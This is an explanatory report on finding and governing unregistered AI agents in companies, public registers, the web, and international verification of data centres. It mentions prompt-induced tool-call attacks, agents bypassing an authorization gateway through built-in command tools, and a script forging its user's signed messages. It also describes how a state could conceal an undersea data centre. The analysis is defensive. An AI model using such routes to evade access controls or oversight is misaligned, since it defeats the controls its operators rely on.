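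Overestimates are also likely. A network log may identify a laptop while a login record identifies a person, which makes matches easy to miss. Two searches that cover different places, such as office laptops and rented cloud services, will overlap little even if each is thorough, so the formula will give too high a total. False alarms also inflate the total, because a false alarm in one search often doesn't appear in the other.

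Calder should therefore choose searches that are likely to miss different agents but could each, in principle, find any of them. A scan for known products and a search of software inventories would be a poor pair. For agents that use the accounting system, at least, a better pair would be a confidential staff survey and a search of that system's log for unusually fast reading. Either might find the analyst's script. But these two searches may not be fully independent, since an employee who hides her script from the survey may also slow it down so that it doesn't stand out in the log.

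Calder could also check for product-less agents directly by picking 50 of its 400 employees' laptops at random and having someone go through the scheduled tasks and scripts on each one with its user. If 3 of the 50 had an unregistered home-made agent, the estimate for the whole company would be 24 laptops, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66.

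## What organisations can do about agents they have not approved

If Calder Freight's check of 50 laptops turned up the analyst's script, the company would have to decide how to handle it and any scripts on the 350 unchecked laptops. It can stop unapproved software from running, refuse unknown callers access to its data and tools, register the agents it finds, or tell the people who run them about its rules. Stopping software and restricting access can work even on agents that nobody has found, but registration and individual notices require a search first.

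### Refusing to run unapproved software

Application control checks each program against a set of rules before the operating system starts it. A rule can identify a program by its publisher's signature, its hash or its folder. Publisher rules keep working after an update, but they usually admit other software from the same publisher too. Hash rules admit only one version of a file, so someone has to renew them with every update. Folder rules are the easiest to maintain, but they are safe only if employees can't copy files into the folder. A company can start by logging the programs its rules would block, and begin blocking once few unexpected programs appear in the log.

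The same approach works for MCP servers and network addresses. Calder's invoice agent reaches its model provider through a gateway, so Calder could block direct connections from office laptops to every model API it knows of. This would stop the analyst's script the next morning, even if nobody knew the script existed. But she could switch to a relay that isn't on Calder's list. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* quotes David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools".

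Application control works only if the company manages the machines and knows what software its employees need. How much it disrupts work varies from office to office. If nobody in billing needs Python for approved work, Calder can remove it from the billing laptops with little disruption, and the script will no longer start. Applying the same rule to software developers would interrupt them many times a day.

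Agents on home computers and rented services would be unaffected, and so would agents delivered in a vendor's signed update. The analyst might also rebuild her script as a spreadsheet macro, which can contact web services.

### Evidence on bans

A company can ban unapproved AI in writing within a day, while application control takes months to set up. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) presents a model in which a ban leaves a company's residual risk close to the baseline. Canale and Soulis cite this result to argue that a ban alone doesn't solve the problem.

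The model has five levels of governance for employees' use of personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT. At Level 1, the company has a written ban and no technical controls. Higher levels add seven kinds of control, including software that stops sensitive data from leaving the company and filters that block web addresses.

Bello and Hastings calculate a "framework gap", the share of the coverage in existing AI governance frameworks that a company can't enforce. They assume that only a quarter of this coverage is enforceable when employees own the accounts, which gives a gap of 0.77 at Level 1. They also assume that technical controls can close up to 90% of that gap. If T is the share of the seven controls that the company has in place, then

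gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9T)

The table applies this formula to each level.

| Level | Controls in place | Framework gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 of 7 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 of 7 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 of 7 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 of 7 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | 7 of 7 | 0.08 |

A ban leaves the gap at the baseline by definition, because the model sets Level 1 as the baseline and gives it no controls. If a company banned unapproved AI and also installed a web filter, T would be 1/7 and the gap would fall to 0.67, the same as at Level 2. The numbers also leave out training and approved alternatives, so the model can't show that either works better than a ban.

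Bello and Hastings say that the model is not empirical and shows only the direction of effects. They varied some of their assumptions and found that the gap always shrank as controls increased, but the formula guarantees this.

In 2023, three Samsung engineers gave ChatGPT proprietary source code, defect-detection algorithms and the transcript of a confidential meeting within about twenty days. Samsung, which had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT, then banned it. In 2026, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth to an unapproved AI application. The bank blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. A block on the bank's own network wouldn't affect a personal device used elsewhere, but tighter access might keep customer records off that device. Neither account includes figures for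 unapproved use before and after the restrictions.

The model understates the case for bans. A ban takes effect at once, is easy to understand, and should stop employees who would follow the rule if they knew about it. A company that has no approved tool yet, and whose secrets would lose their value if they leaked, could reasonably ban unapproved AI for a few months. The only organisation in the Australian study to report no shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early, though it couldn't see what staff did on their phones.

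The main objection to a ban is that it leads employees to hide their use. Suppose 100 employees use unapproved AI and the company can see 60 of them. After a ban, 50 carry on, but they are more careful and the company can see only 5. The ban has halved the number of users, but the number the company can't see has risen from 40 to 45. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the company was doing about the 60 it could see. If it was doing nothing, it has lost little by seeing fewer.

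A written ban would stop the analyst from using her script only if she read the ban, realised that forty lines of Python counted as an AI tool, and was willing to go back to checking rates by hand.

### Guarding data and tools

A company can put a gateway in front of its data and tools instead of controlling what runs. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate computer, for which the agent has no credentials. When a user sends the agent a message, her software signs it with her secret key. The signature also covers the time and a random number that the gateway will accept only once, so nobody can reuse a copied message.

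Before each tool call, the agent must send the gateway the identifier of the user's latest signed message. The gateway checks whether that user's role permits the tool, whether details such as the recipient or file path are acceptable, and whether the agent has made too many calls. It refuses calls to any tool its policy doesn't list. The gateway can also hold the tools' passwords and use them only after it has approved a call.

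Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks based on real incidents. The models he fully evaluated refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks without the gateway, and no attack succeeded when it was in place. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that attackers had induced, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient.

These results apply only to calls that pass through the gateway. When Kodathala left two agent programs with their built-in tools for running commands, opening files and using the web, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. A company that wants the gateway to check every action has to disable such tools and close every other route to its data. It can do this for an agent it knows about, but nobody at Calder would have disabled the command line in the analyst's script.

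If Calder put this gateway in front of its accounting system, the script might fail at seven in the morning without a recent signed message from the analyst. But a script running under her account may be able to read her key and sign a message itself. Kodathala assumes that users' keys stay secret. Calder would also have to put the accounting system's ordinary screens behind the gateway, or the script could use those instead.

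Reducing what each login can do is often simpler, and it matters more with agents, which may use permissions that their users never touch. ITPro's *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats?* cites a report by the data security company Cyera, which found that people never use 96% of enterprise permissions and that 31% of workers can change or delete data. Cyera sells related products, but Calder could check its own permissions without relying on these figures.

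The analyst needs to correct suppliers' details, so Calder can't make her login read-only. But it could let her change addresses and phone numbers while requiring a second person to approve any change of bank details. This would protect the company whether small print on an invoice caused her script to enter false bank details or a fraudster tricked her into entering them herself. The approval would take a few minutes whenever a supplier changes banks. The script could still read everything she can read, and Calder would have no control over an agent working on invoices she had already copied to another computer.

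### Bringing found agents into the registry

Once Calder finds the script, it can put the script through the same process as the invoice agent. The analyst would fill in the request form and name herself as owner. The security team would probably remove the tool that runs commands, supply an approved program for converting scans, and give the agent its own identity with read-only access to invoices and rates. The team would also send the agent's model requests through Calder's gateway.

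A registration gate makes this process compulsory for new agents, because the identity system issues credentials only to agents with an approved entry. For an existing agent, the company must also shut down the original version. If the analyst's original script stays on her laptop with her login and personal API key, Calder will have a registered agent on a server and an unregistered copy on the laptop.

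NHIMG recommends that every agent have a business owner, a technical owner and a documented way to revoke its access. It also says that after an incident, responsibility should lie with the people who manage the access the agent used, not with the team that discovered the agent. Otherwise, a team that looks for shadow agents risks taking the blame for the ones it finds.

Registration also needs the builder's cooperation, which depends partly on how long registering takes. hoop.dev's *Shadow AI in autonomous agent*, a post by a company that develops an access gateway, argues that engineers will request access properly if it takes a minute, but will copy a credential if it takes a ticket and three days. The post gives no data, but its explanation fits the research on shadow IT, in which slow IT departments are a common complaint.

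Reviews can become slow. If Calder's employees submit five scripts a month and the security team can review only three, the queue grows by two a month, and after a year the next applicant waits about eight months. Approving a class of low-risk agents in advance would shorten the queue, but that class should probably not include a script that reads supplier invoices and can run commands.

Registration does nothing about agents that the company hasn't found, and it works poorly for an MCP server that an agent created and nobody owns. The company may have to disconnect such a server and wait to see who reports a problem.

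### Informing the user

Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to inform people and never to block their software. They argue that a company that blocks tools it can't see will push employees towards personal devices and lose the visibility it had. They also think most people who run unapproved agents act in good faith, and that companies already have other products to block programs and addresses.

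When a scan finds an unapproved agent with at least medium confidence, a window opens on the user's screen. It lists the tools that the scan detected, marks each as approved or not, and shows the company's text with a link to its AI policy and a contact address. The window has no close button, and the user must tick a box before its only button works. The program then records the user's account identifier, the version of the text and the list of tools. The notice returns after every scan that detects the agent, because acknowledging the policy doesn't exempt anyone from it.

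Microsoft chose differently for its own detection of shadow AI. Its deployment guidance, as Canale and Soulis quote it, says that "end users are not notified or affected". This avoids interruptions, but employees don't learn that they need to change anything.

The acknowledgement is useful evidence that the company showed a particular text to a particular account. It doesn't prove that the user read the text, agreed with the policy or stopped using the agent. Canale and Soulis point out that any program running under the user's account, including an agent with a command line, could write the same event. They suggest sending the acknowledgement through an authenticated channel to the part of the detector that runs with system rights. This would make forgery harder, although people could still click without reading.

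Whether notices change behaviour depends largely on why people break the rules. In the shadow IT research described earlier, most employees who broke IT rules did so unknowingly. But Bello and Hastings cite survey evidence that most people use unapproved tools despite knowing the policy. If most of Calder's employees don't know the rule, a notice could be enough. If most know it and ignore it, they need a better approved tool, and an hourly reminder will mainly annoy them. Canale and Soulis tested how well their program detects agents, but not how people respond to the notice.

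False alarms also do more harm when they interrupt employees than when they add a line to an analyst's list. If a detector wrongly flagged 485 laptops, as in the earlier example of a company with 10,000, hourly notices could interrupt each of those employees eight times a day. Canale and Soulis therefore recommend that the program at first report what it finds without showing notices.

The analyst might never see a notice, because an hourly scan would usually miss her script. Since she isn't hiding anything, an email to all staff explaining that home-made scripts count as agents might reach her sooner.

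### Limits on monitoring employees

Software that looks for agents on laptops also collects information about the laptops' users. Canale and Soulis discuss the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and French labour law, which they consider among the strictest frameworks. Suppose Calder opens an office in Lyon with 60 employees and wants to run Agent Detector there.

Under the GDPR, Calder needs a legal basis for handling the data. Canale and Soulis expect a private employer to rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Public authorities can't use this basis when performing their official tasks. Consent is rarely suitable, because employees are seldom free to refuse their employer. Clicking the button on Agent Detector's notice therefore doesn't count as consent to monitoring.

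The GDPR also limits Calder to the data it needs for its purpose. To find an agent, Calder may need the name of a tool, but it does not need the text of an employee's prompts. Calder must tell employees what it collects. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to their rights, Calder must also assess whether it is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that they need this assessment for a program that scans every laptop every hour.

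French labour law also requires Calder to tell employees about a monitoring device before the device collects their personal information. Because the company has at least 50 employees, it must also inform and consult the works council, which represents staff, before introducing the device. If the monitoring restricts employees' rights, Calder must be able to show that the work calls for the restriction and that the restriction goes no further than its purpose requires. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work.

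The works council and the employees in Lyon therefore have to know about a silent test phase before it starts, even if no notices appear on their screens. Some employees may delete or register their scripts when they hear about the test. This would be good for Calder, but the test would then underestimate how many unregistered scripts there were before.

Even a list of tool names can become revealing. Canale and Soulis note that hourly records add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Listing devices instead of names doesn't avoid this, since most laptops have one user. Calder would have to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them. The timeline could also mislead, because the analyst's script starts at seven and someone reading the records might think she was working when she was still on the train.

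Calder could find the script more reliably by comparing the accounting system's log with the network log, but it would have to examine how fast a named employee opened particular records. In Lyon, this would probably be harder to justify than a scan for tools, especially if Calder had not asked its staff first.

### Whether to search first or guard access first

hoop.dev argues that companies should guard access before they try to list their agents, because engineers create agents faster than a central team can list them. If every route to a company's systems requires an identity issued by an access gateway, an unregistered agent can't reach anything important, even if the company doesn't know it exists. NHIMG also considers inventory too slow to be the main defence and wants every approved agent to sign its calls.

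How far an inventory lags depends on how often the company searches and how much each search finds. Suppose employees create c agents a month, the company searches every T months, and each search finds a share r of the agents it had not yet found. If the agents keep running until the company finds them, the average number of unknown agents settles at

unknown agents = cT × (1/r − 1/2)

With five new agents a month, a perfect search every three months leaves an average of 7.5 agents unknown. A monthly search that finds half of them leaves the same number. A perfect weekly search would leave fewer than one. hoop.dev is right that a gap always remains, but the company can make it small for agents that are easy to detect. The number of agents that its searches can't detect keeps growing.

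The argument for searching for unapproved agents first is that access controls can't distinguish an agent from the person whose login it uses. NHIMG says that unregistered agents "have nothing to present" when a system requires an identity, but a script that uses an analyst's login to an accounting system presents the analyst's valid identity. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check whose authority an agent is using and for what task, as well as which credential it holds. An ordinary employee login contains no information about the task, so the accounting system can't make that check.

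This also undermines hoop.dev's claim that running all access through one gateway automatically gives a company an inventory by logging every identity that reaches a system. The log would show an agent that had its own identity, but it would record the analyst's script as the analyst.

Guarding access is the better starting point for tools that only agents and other programs use, and for limiting damage. This week, Calder can start requiring a second person to approve new bank details, without knowing whether it has 12 unapproved scripts or 200. Organisations need to search for agents that use employees' logins, agents that work on copied data, and leftover MCP servers that make no requests until something uses them.

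The two positions overlap. Canale and Soulis, who built a detector, also recommend limiting permissions, and hoop.dev advises companies to keep an inventory but not to rely on it as their main control.

### Official guidance

The NCSC published advice on shadow AI on September 7, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC told organisations to aim to reduce shadow AI because they are unlikely to eliminate it. It cited Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used AI tools that their employer had not approved. This figure, again, is not a count of agents.

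In passages quoted by ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the NCSC warns that when security policies don't meet business needs, employees will probably keep adopting AI services before their employer can assess them. It wants organisations to find out why staff use unapproved tools, offer secure alternatives and encourage people to discuss security problems openly. ITPro describes this advice as a call for a crackdown, but the passages it quotes are milder. The agency had taken a similar position on older technology in *Spotlight on shadow IT* (Simon B, 2023), which says that technical controls are only part of the solution.

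The Australian government's *Manage unapproved AI use* also recommends making it safe for staff to be open about their AI use. It says some may hide it because they worry that it counts as cheating, or that colleagues will think them lazy or less capable. For Calder, this is a reason to promise that nobody who reports a script by a certain date will face discipline. The promise would be easy to make and could reveal scripts that no scan would find.

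Separate advice covers agents that organisations deploy on purpose. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) is joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on May 1. In its summary, which New Business republished, the NCSC advises organisations to start small, use agents only for low-risk tasks and apply established security controls from the outset. Greenberg quotes a stricter test from the guidance, under which an agent isn't ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

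Calder could use the same test to decide whether to register an agent it has found. The analyst's script fails now because the accounting system records the script's actions as hers and nothing limits the commands it can run. It might pass if it had its own identity, read-only access and no command line.

In later advice, reported in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the NCSC calls for managed access, human oversight, sandboxing (running an agent in a restricted environment), logging and an emergency shutdown. Calder can stop its invoice agent by disabling the agent's identity. The script uses the analyst's own account, so to stop it from reaching the mailbox and the accounting system, Calder would have to suspend that account, which would also stop her from working.

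In the concept paper described earlier, NIST asks companies for their views on agent identity but doesn't yet set requirements. A company that builds a registration gate now should therefore expect to revise its entries once NIST decides what an agent's identity should contain.

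## Unregistered AI beyond a single organisation

Calder Freight owns its laptops, issues its logins and can suspend the analyst's account. Outside a single company, nobody holds all of these powers. A government can keep a register of AI systems without owning any of the computers they run on. A website can turn visitors away but can't see what is running on their machines. If states agreed to limit AI development, each would have to check data centres that another state controls. An unregistered system is still one missing from a list it should be on, but it may be unclear who keeps that list and who can act when a system is left off it.

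### Public registers

The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether people can repay a loan. The European Commission maintains the database, and the company that supplies a system, called the provider, must register the system there before putting it on the market. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU that sell there.

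In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The article on registration isn't in the postponed sections, but those sections decide which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see what a provider would have to register before December 2027.

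Some systems for listed uses are not classed as high-risk because they pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare work that a person then completes. The Commission originally proposed ending registration for these systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies advised against this, arguing that it would undermine accountability and public trust. Under the final law, providers must still register these systems but can submit less information. They must also document why a system is not high-risk, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

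Even if registration is perfectly enforced, the database will be incomplete, because the high-risk rules mostly exempt systems already on the market when the rules take effect. Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027. It can keep selling that tool to new customers for years without falling under the rules, unless it significantly changes the design. (Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.) A rival that launches a similar tool in January 2028 has to register it at once. An employer that finds only the newer tool in the database can't conclude that the older one is illegal.

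National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises most of those whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, carry out inspections, impose fines and order a provider to withdraw a system. To force a provider to cooperate, it can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a violation by one of these providers, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

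An authority could find an unregistered hiring tool by comparing the products on sale with the entries in the database or by following up a complaint from a rejected applicant. The provider can't hide its product completely, because it has to find customers. Authorities can hardly begin to act on missing entries before the high-risk rules apply. When the AI Office finds a violation, it will have to publish its decision and name the company.

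Since 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have imposed a comparable requirement. A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The national internet regulator can have other organisations take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks the rules. Here too, a service must be visible to attract users, so the regulator can find it in much the same way they do.

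Neither register would contain the analyst's script. Checking invoices isn't one of the EU's high-risk uses, and the Chinese measures exempt companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. Both registers also list systems or services, not each running copy. If a thousand employers used the same hiring tool, the EU database could describe it in one entry.

### Agents that visit websites

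No authority is responsible for listing the agents on the open web. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish this setting from a single company and from a marketplace whose members accept common rules. On the open web, nobody can require every agent to have an identity, so coverage is "incomplete by construction". A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control, and no comparable body issues them to agents that people host at home.

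Programs that request web pages normally send a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the browser or other software. The sender can write anything in it, but a signature is harder to fake. In schemes such as Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its requests with its operator's key, so a website can check which operator is responsible. Like other forms of binding, this identifies only the agents that take part. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator wants it to go unrecognised, so a website that refused every unsigned request would also turn away human customers.

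Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, have been in court over an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

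Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and stay out of the parts of the site that need a login. Amazon complained that the Assistant did neither and that Amazon couldn't distinguish its activity from a customer's, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products on its store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

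Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and its Californian counterpart. Amazon said that the Assistant worsened the shopping experience and created privacy weaknesses, and that AI traffic forced it to filter out false ad views before charging advertisers (eMarketer, *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*). In its opening brief on appeal, Perplexity argued that an agent shopping at a customer's direction does nothing different from a person using a web browser (Law360, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order*, 2026). Three weeks later, Amazon called the Assistant "a textbook violation" of the law in its filing (Konnath, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, 2026).

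The courts disagreed about whose permission mattered. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the customers' permission made no difference. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. It held that the user, with the Assistant's help, is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity had accessed them illegally.

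The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said this conclusion was legally and technically right. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

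The ruling concerns only a temporary order under two anti-hacking laws, the case has gone back to the lower court, and the judges noted the limits of their decision (*9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity*, Mealey's, 2026). It doesn't oblige Amazon to serve any agent it can recognise. But it leaves Amazon in a position similar to that of Calder's accounting system, which treats anything done under a valid login as the owner's action. Calder can at least order the analyst to register her script, whereas Amazon can't give its customers orders about the software on their own computers.

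The Assistant is also an easy case in one respect, because Perplexity knows about it and helps to run it, and Amazon could sue Perplexity. If a customer had written her own short shopping script, Amazon would have had no company to ask for a user-agent string.

### Registers that contain too many agents

The examples so far involve agents missing from a register, but an open register can also contain far too many entries, because one person can register the same agent under many names. Reid and colleagues cite an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents with more than 1.5 million registered agents. The investigators could find only around 17,000 people behind them, or roughly one for every 88 agents.

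Using duplicate identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack, can distort a register's ratings as well as its statistics. One agent can use three identities to praise a fourth, and a buyer who checks the ratings will see what look like three independent recommendations. An agent that has cheated someone can also return under a new name. Reid and colleagues suggest tying every identity to an accountable person whom the register has verified, so that other agents can tell when several identities have the same owner. This would work for agents that join the register, but it requires identity checks that are expensive to run for millions of people.

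Payments are a better place to check for unregistered agents. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to make purchases. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made the payment. Agents have a reason to use such a service because it lets them buy things. But if a shop also accepts ordinary card details, an agent that has its user's card number can enter it just as the user would.

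When a company can't tell who is calling, Reid and colleagues recommend limiting what any caller can do. A shop's automated help desk could answer questions and look up orders for everyone but leave refunds above a certain sum to a member of staff. This is the same idea as Calder's second approval for new bank details, and it works whether the request comes from a customer, a registered agent or an undeclared one.

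### Checking for undeclared data centres

If states one day agree to limit the training or use of the most powerful AI models, each would need to know that the others weren't secretly breaking the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides this problem in two. Inspectors would have to verify that each state uses its AI chips as declared, and that there are no large undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A state could answer every question about its declared data centres honestly and still run a hidden one. This resembles the difference between Calder's pass rate and its coverage.

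The paper proposes six largely independent ways of checking:

- Security features in the chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could intercept their data and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use, which should match that work.
- Whistleblower programmes could encourage employees to report violations.
- Inspectors could interview employees.
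- Intelligence agencies could gather information by their usual methods.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources, such as news reports, as less reliable supplements to these six. They expect that it will be possible to circumvent the chip features and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. The three methods that rely on people could start sooner and don't require access to a hidden site's chips, but they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

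*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret buildings. Inspectors would start with each state's declaration, visit its data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. They would also monitor chip factories so that new chips were counted as they were made. Monitoring factories is much easier than monitoring every warehouse that might contain advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them.

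Suppose supplier records show that a country has received 500,000 AI chips. Inspectors count 470,000 in declared data centres, and disposal records account for another 10,000. That leaves 20,000 chips, or about 4%, unaccounted for. The supplier records provide a total that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to register, which Calder had no way to get. With that total, inspectors can tell that chips are missing before they know where to look.

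They could then use the other sources to narrow the search. Shipping records might show where the missing chips were last seen. Satellite images might reveal a new power line to an old factory, and job advertisements might show that a nearby employer was hiring data centre technicians. None of this would prove a violation, since the factory could be making batteries, but it would help inspectors decide which site to ask to visit and which employees to interview. If the state refused the visit, the refusal would also give the other parties some information.

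The missing chips might also be a bookkeeping error, or they might be in four places with 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart use sites of that size to illustrate why inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Improvements in distributed training could let several small or medium-sized sites train one large model together. The method also fails if smugglers move chips without records or if an undeclared factory makes them.

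Chips could eventually report their own locations. A chip would sign replies to servers around the world, and each server would measure how long its reply took. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away:

maximum distance = ½ × 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s = 1,500 km

A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, because a nearby chip can delay its answer. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could send the reply from another location. Chips used for these checks would need better protection against tampering than current ones have, whereas inspectors with simple equipment such as cameras could start work as soon as states let them in.

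### Could a state hide a data centre under the sea?

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly train a model on the seabed with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Such a data center would need about 150 to 200 megawatts. Microsoft's best-known underwater test, off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 megawatts.

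Powering and cooling an undersea data centre would be manageable. Existing undersea cables carry far more electricity than it would need, and cold seawater cools computers well. Fewer than 1% of the servers Microsoft ran underwater failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land.

Maintenance would be much harder. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. Many common repairs involve unplugging a part or cleaning a cable by hand, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but this would be slow and expensive. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a well-resourced state could do it, and only if it cared more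 about secrecy than efficiency.

Once such a site was running, its heat would be difficult to detect. The rise in water temperature is approximately

ΔT = P / (C × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released per second, C is the heat that warms a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site and d is the depth over which the heat mixes. For a 200-megawatt site 100 metres wide, with heat mixing through the top 10 metres, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the rise to about 0.3°C. That is within the natural variation of the sea surface, and coastal currents are usually faster. In calm inland water, a 150-megawatt site could raise the temperature by roughly 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, so a lake would be a poor place to hide one.

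Detecting the site by sound would work slightly better. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Wind farms, pumping stations and ships' generators hum at the same frequencies, so inspectors would struggle to tell them from the site, just as agent detectors struggle with behavioural twins. To confirm what they had heard, inspectors would probably have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar, which the other state could easily notice.

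The best time to detect an undersea site would be during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure-resistant hulls. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables the site would need. Satellites can monitor the shipyards and track the ships, including those that switch off their transponders. But the finished site would not be visible to satellites, and a cable laid before the agreement began might attract no attention. Repair ships would then be the main thing to look for.

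These are rough calculations, not field tests. The estimate of the hum's loudness could be wrong by 15 decibels either way, and many figures for existing underwater sites come from vendors or the press. The overall ranking seems more reliable than the numbers. Teague and colleagues think a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or disguise the site as an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can make repairs and lorries can deliver equipment. Tracking the chips would help in all of these cases, because the state has to obtain them wherever it builds.

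### Why small agents are harder to register

The table compares the settings, with Calder included for reference.

| Setting | Who keeps the register | Who can refuse service | How an undeclared system might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder's agents | The security team | Calder, through its logins and gateway | Logs, scans and staff surveys |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The European Commission | National authorities or the AI Office | Complaints and checks of products on sale |
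| Public generative AI in China | The internet regulator | The regulator | Its offer to the public |
| Agents on the open web | Nobody for the whole web | Each website or payment company | Unusual behaviour, or the operator's own disclosure |
| Data centres under an agreement | A body that the states choose | Chip suppliers and the states | Missing chips, construction, power use and informants |

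A large data centre leaves physical traces and depends on a few suppliers, because it needs a building, a power supply, technicians and tens of thousands of chips from an industry small enough to watch. A small agent like the analyst's script has neither property. Her laptop uses about the same power whether or not the script is running, because the model runs elsewhere, and she only needed to buy things that other people also buy for harmless reasons.

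Her model provider is a partial exception. It has her account and payment details and could cut her off, so a regulator could approach it. But it sees only the requests to its model, not the loop or the login at the other end. It would need to ask what each customer was building, and it couldn't easily check the answers. If she switched to a downloaded model, there would be no provider to ask.

This also limits what an agreement about data centres could do about agents. Inspectors might find where someone trained a forbidden model, but by then copies could be running on smaller machines elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy, because an inspector has to know about all of them. They suggest keeping the model's weights inside a closely watched data centre, which is no longer possible once the weights are public.

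### Registration as a policy

If a law required people to register every AI agent, it would therefore mostly be law-abiding owners who registered theirs. To find the rest, officials would have to examine private computers, which would be intrusive and, judging by the detector tests described earlier, would still miss many short scripts. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so that states can oversee the largest projects without intruding on smaller ones.

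Registration makes more sense when the registrar can estimate how many entries to expect and can withhold something unregistered systems need. Chips meet both conditions fairly well. Public AI services partly meet them, because they have to advertise and a regulator can order them off the market. An agent that runs on its owner's laptop and uses her login meets neither condition.

A legal duty to register is still useful for smaller systems. If a provider leaves its hiring tool out of the EU database after the rules apply to it, an authority can penalise the omission without proving that the tool harmed anyone. The duty also gives honest companies a clear standard and customers something to check before they buy. A government could reasonably want these benefits, as long as it didn't treat the number of entries as the number of systems that exist.

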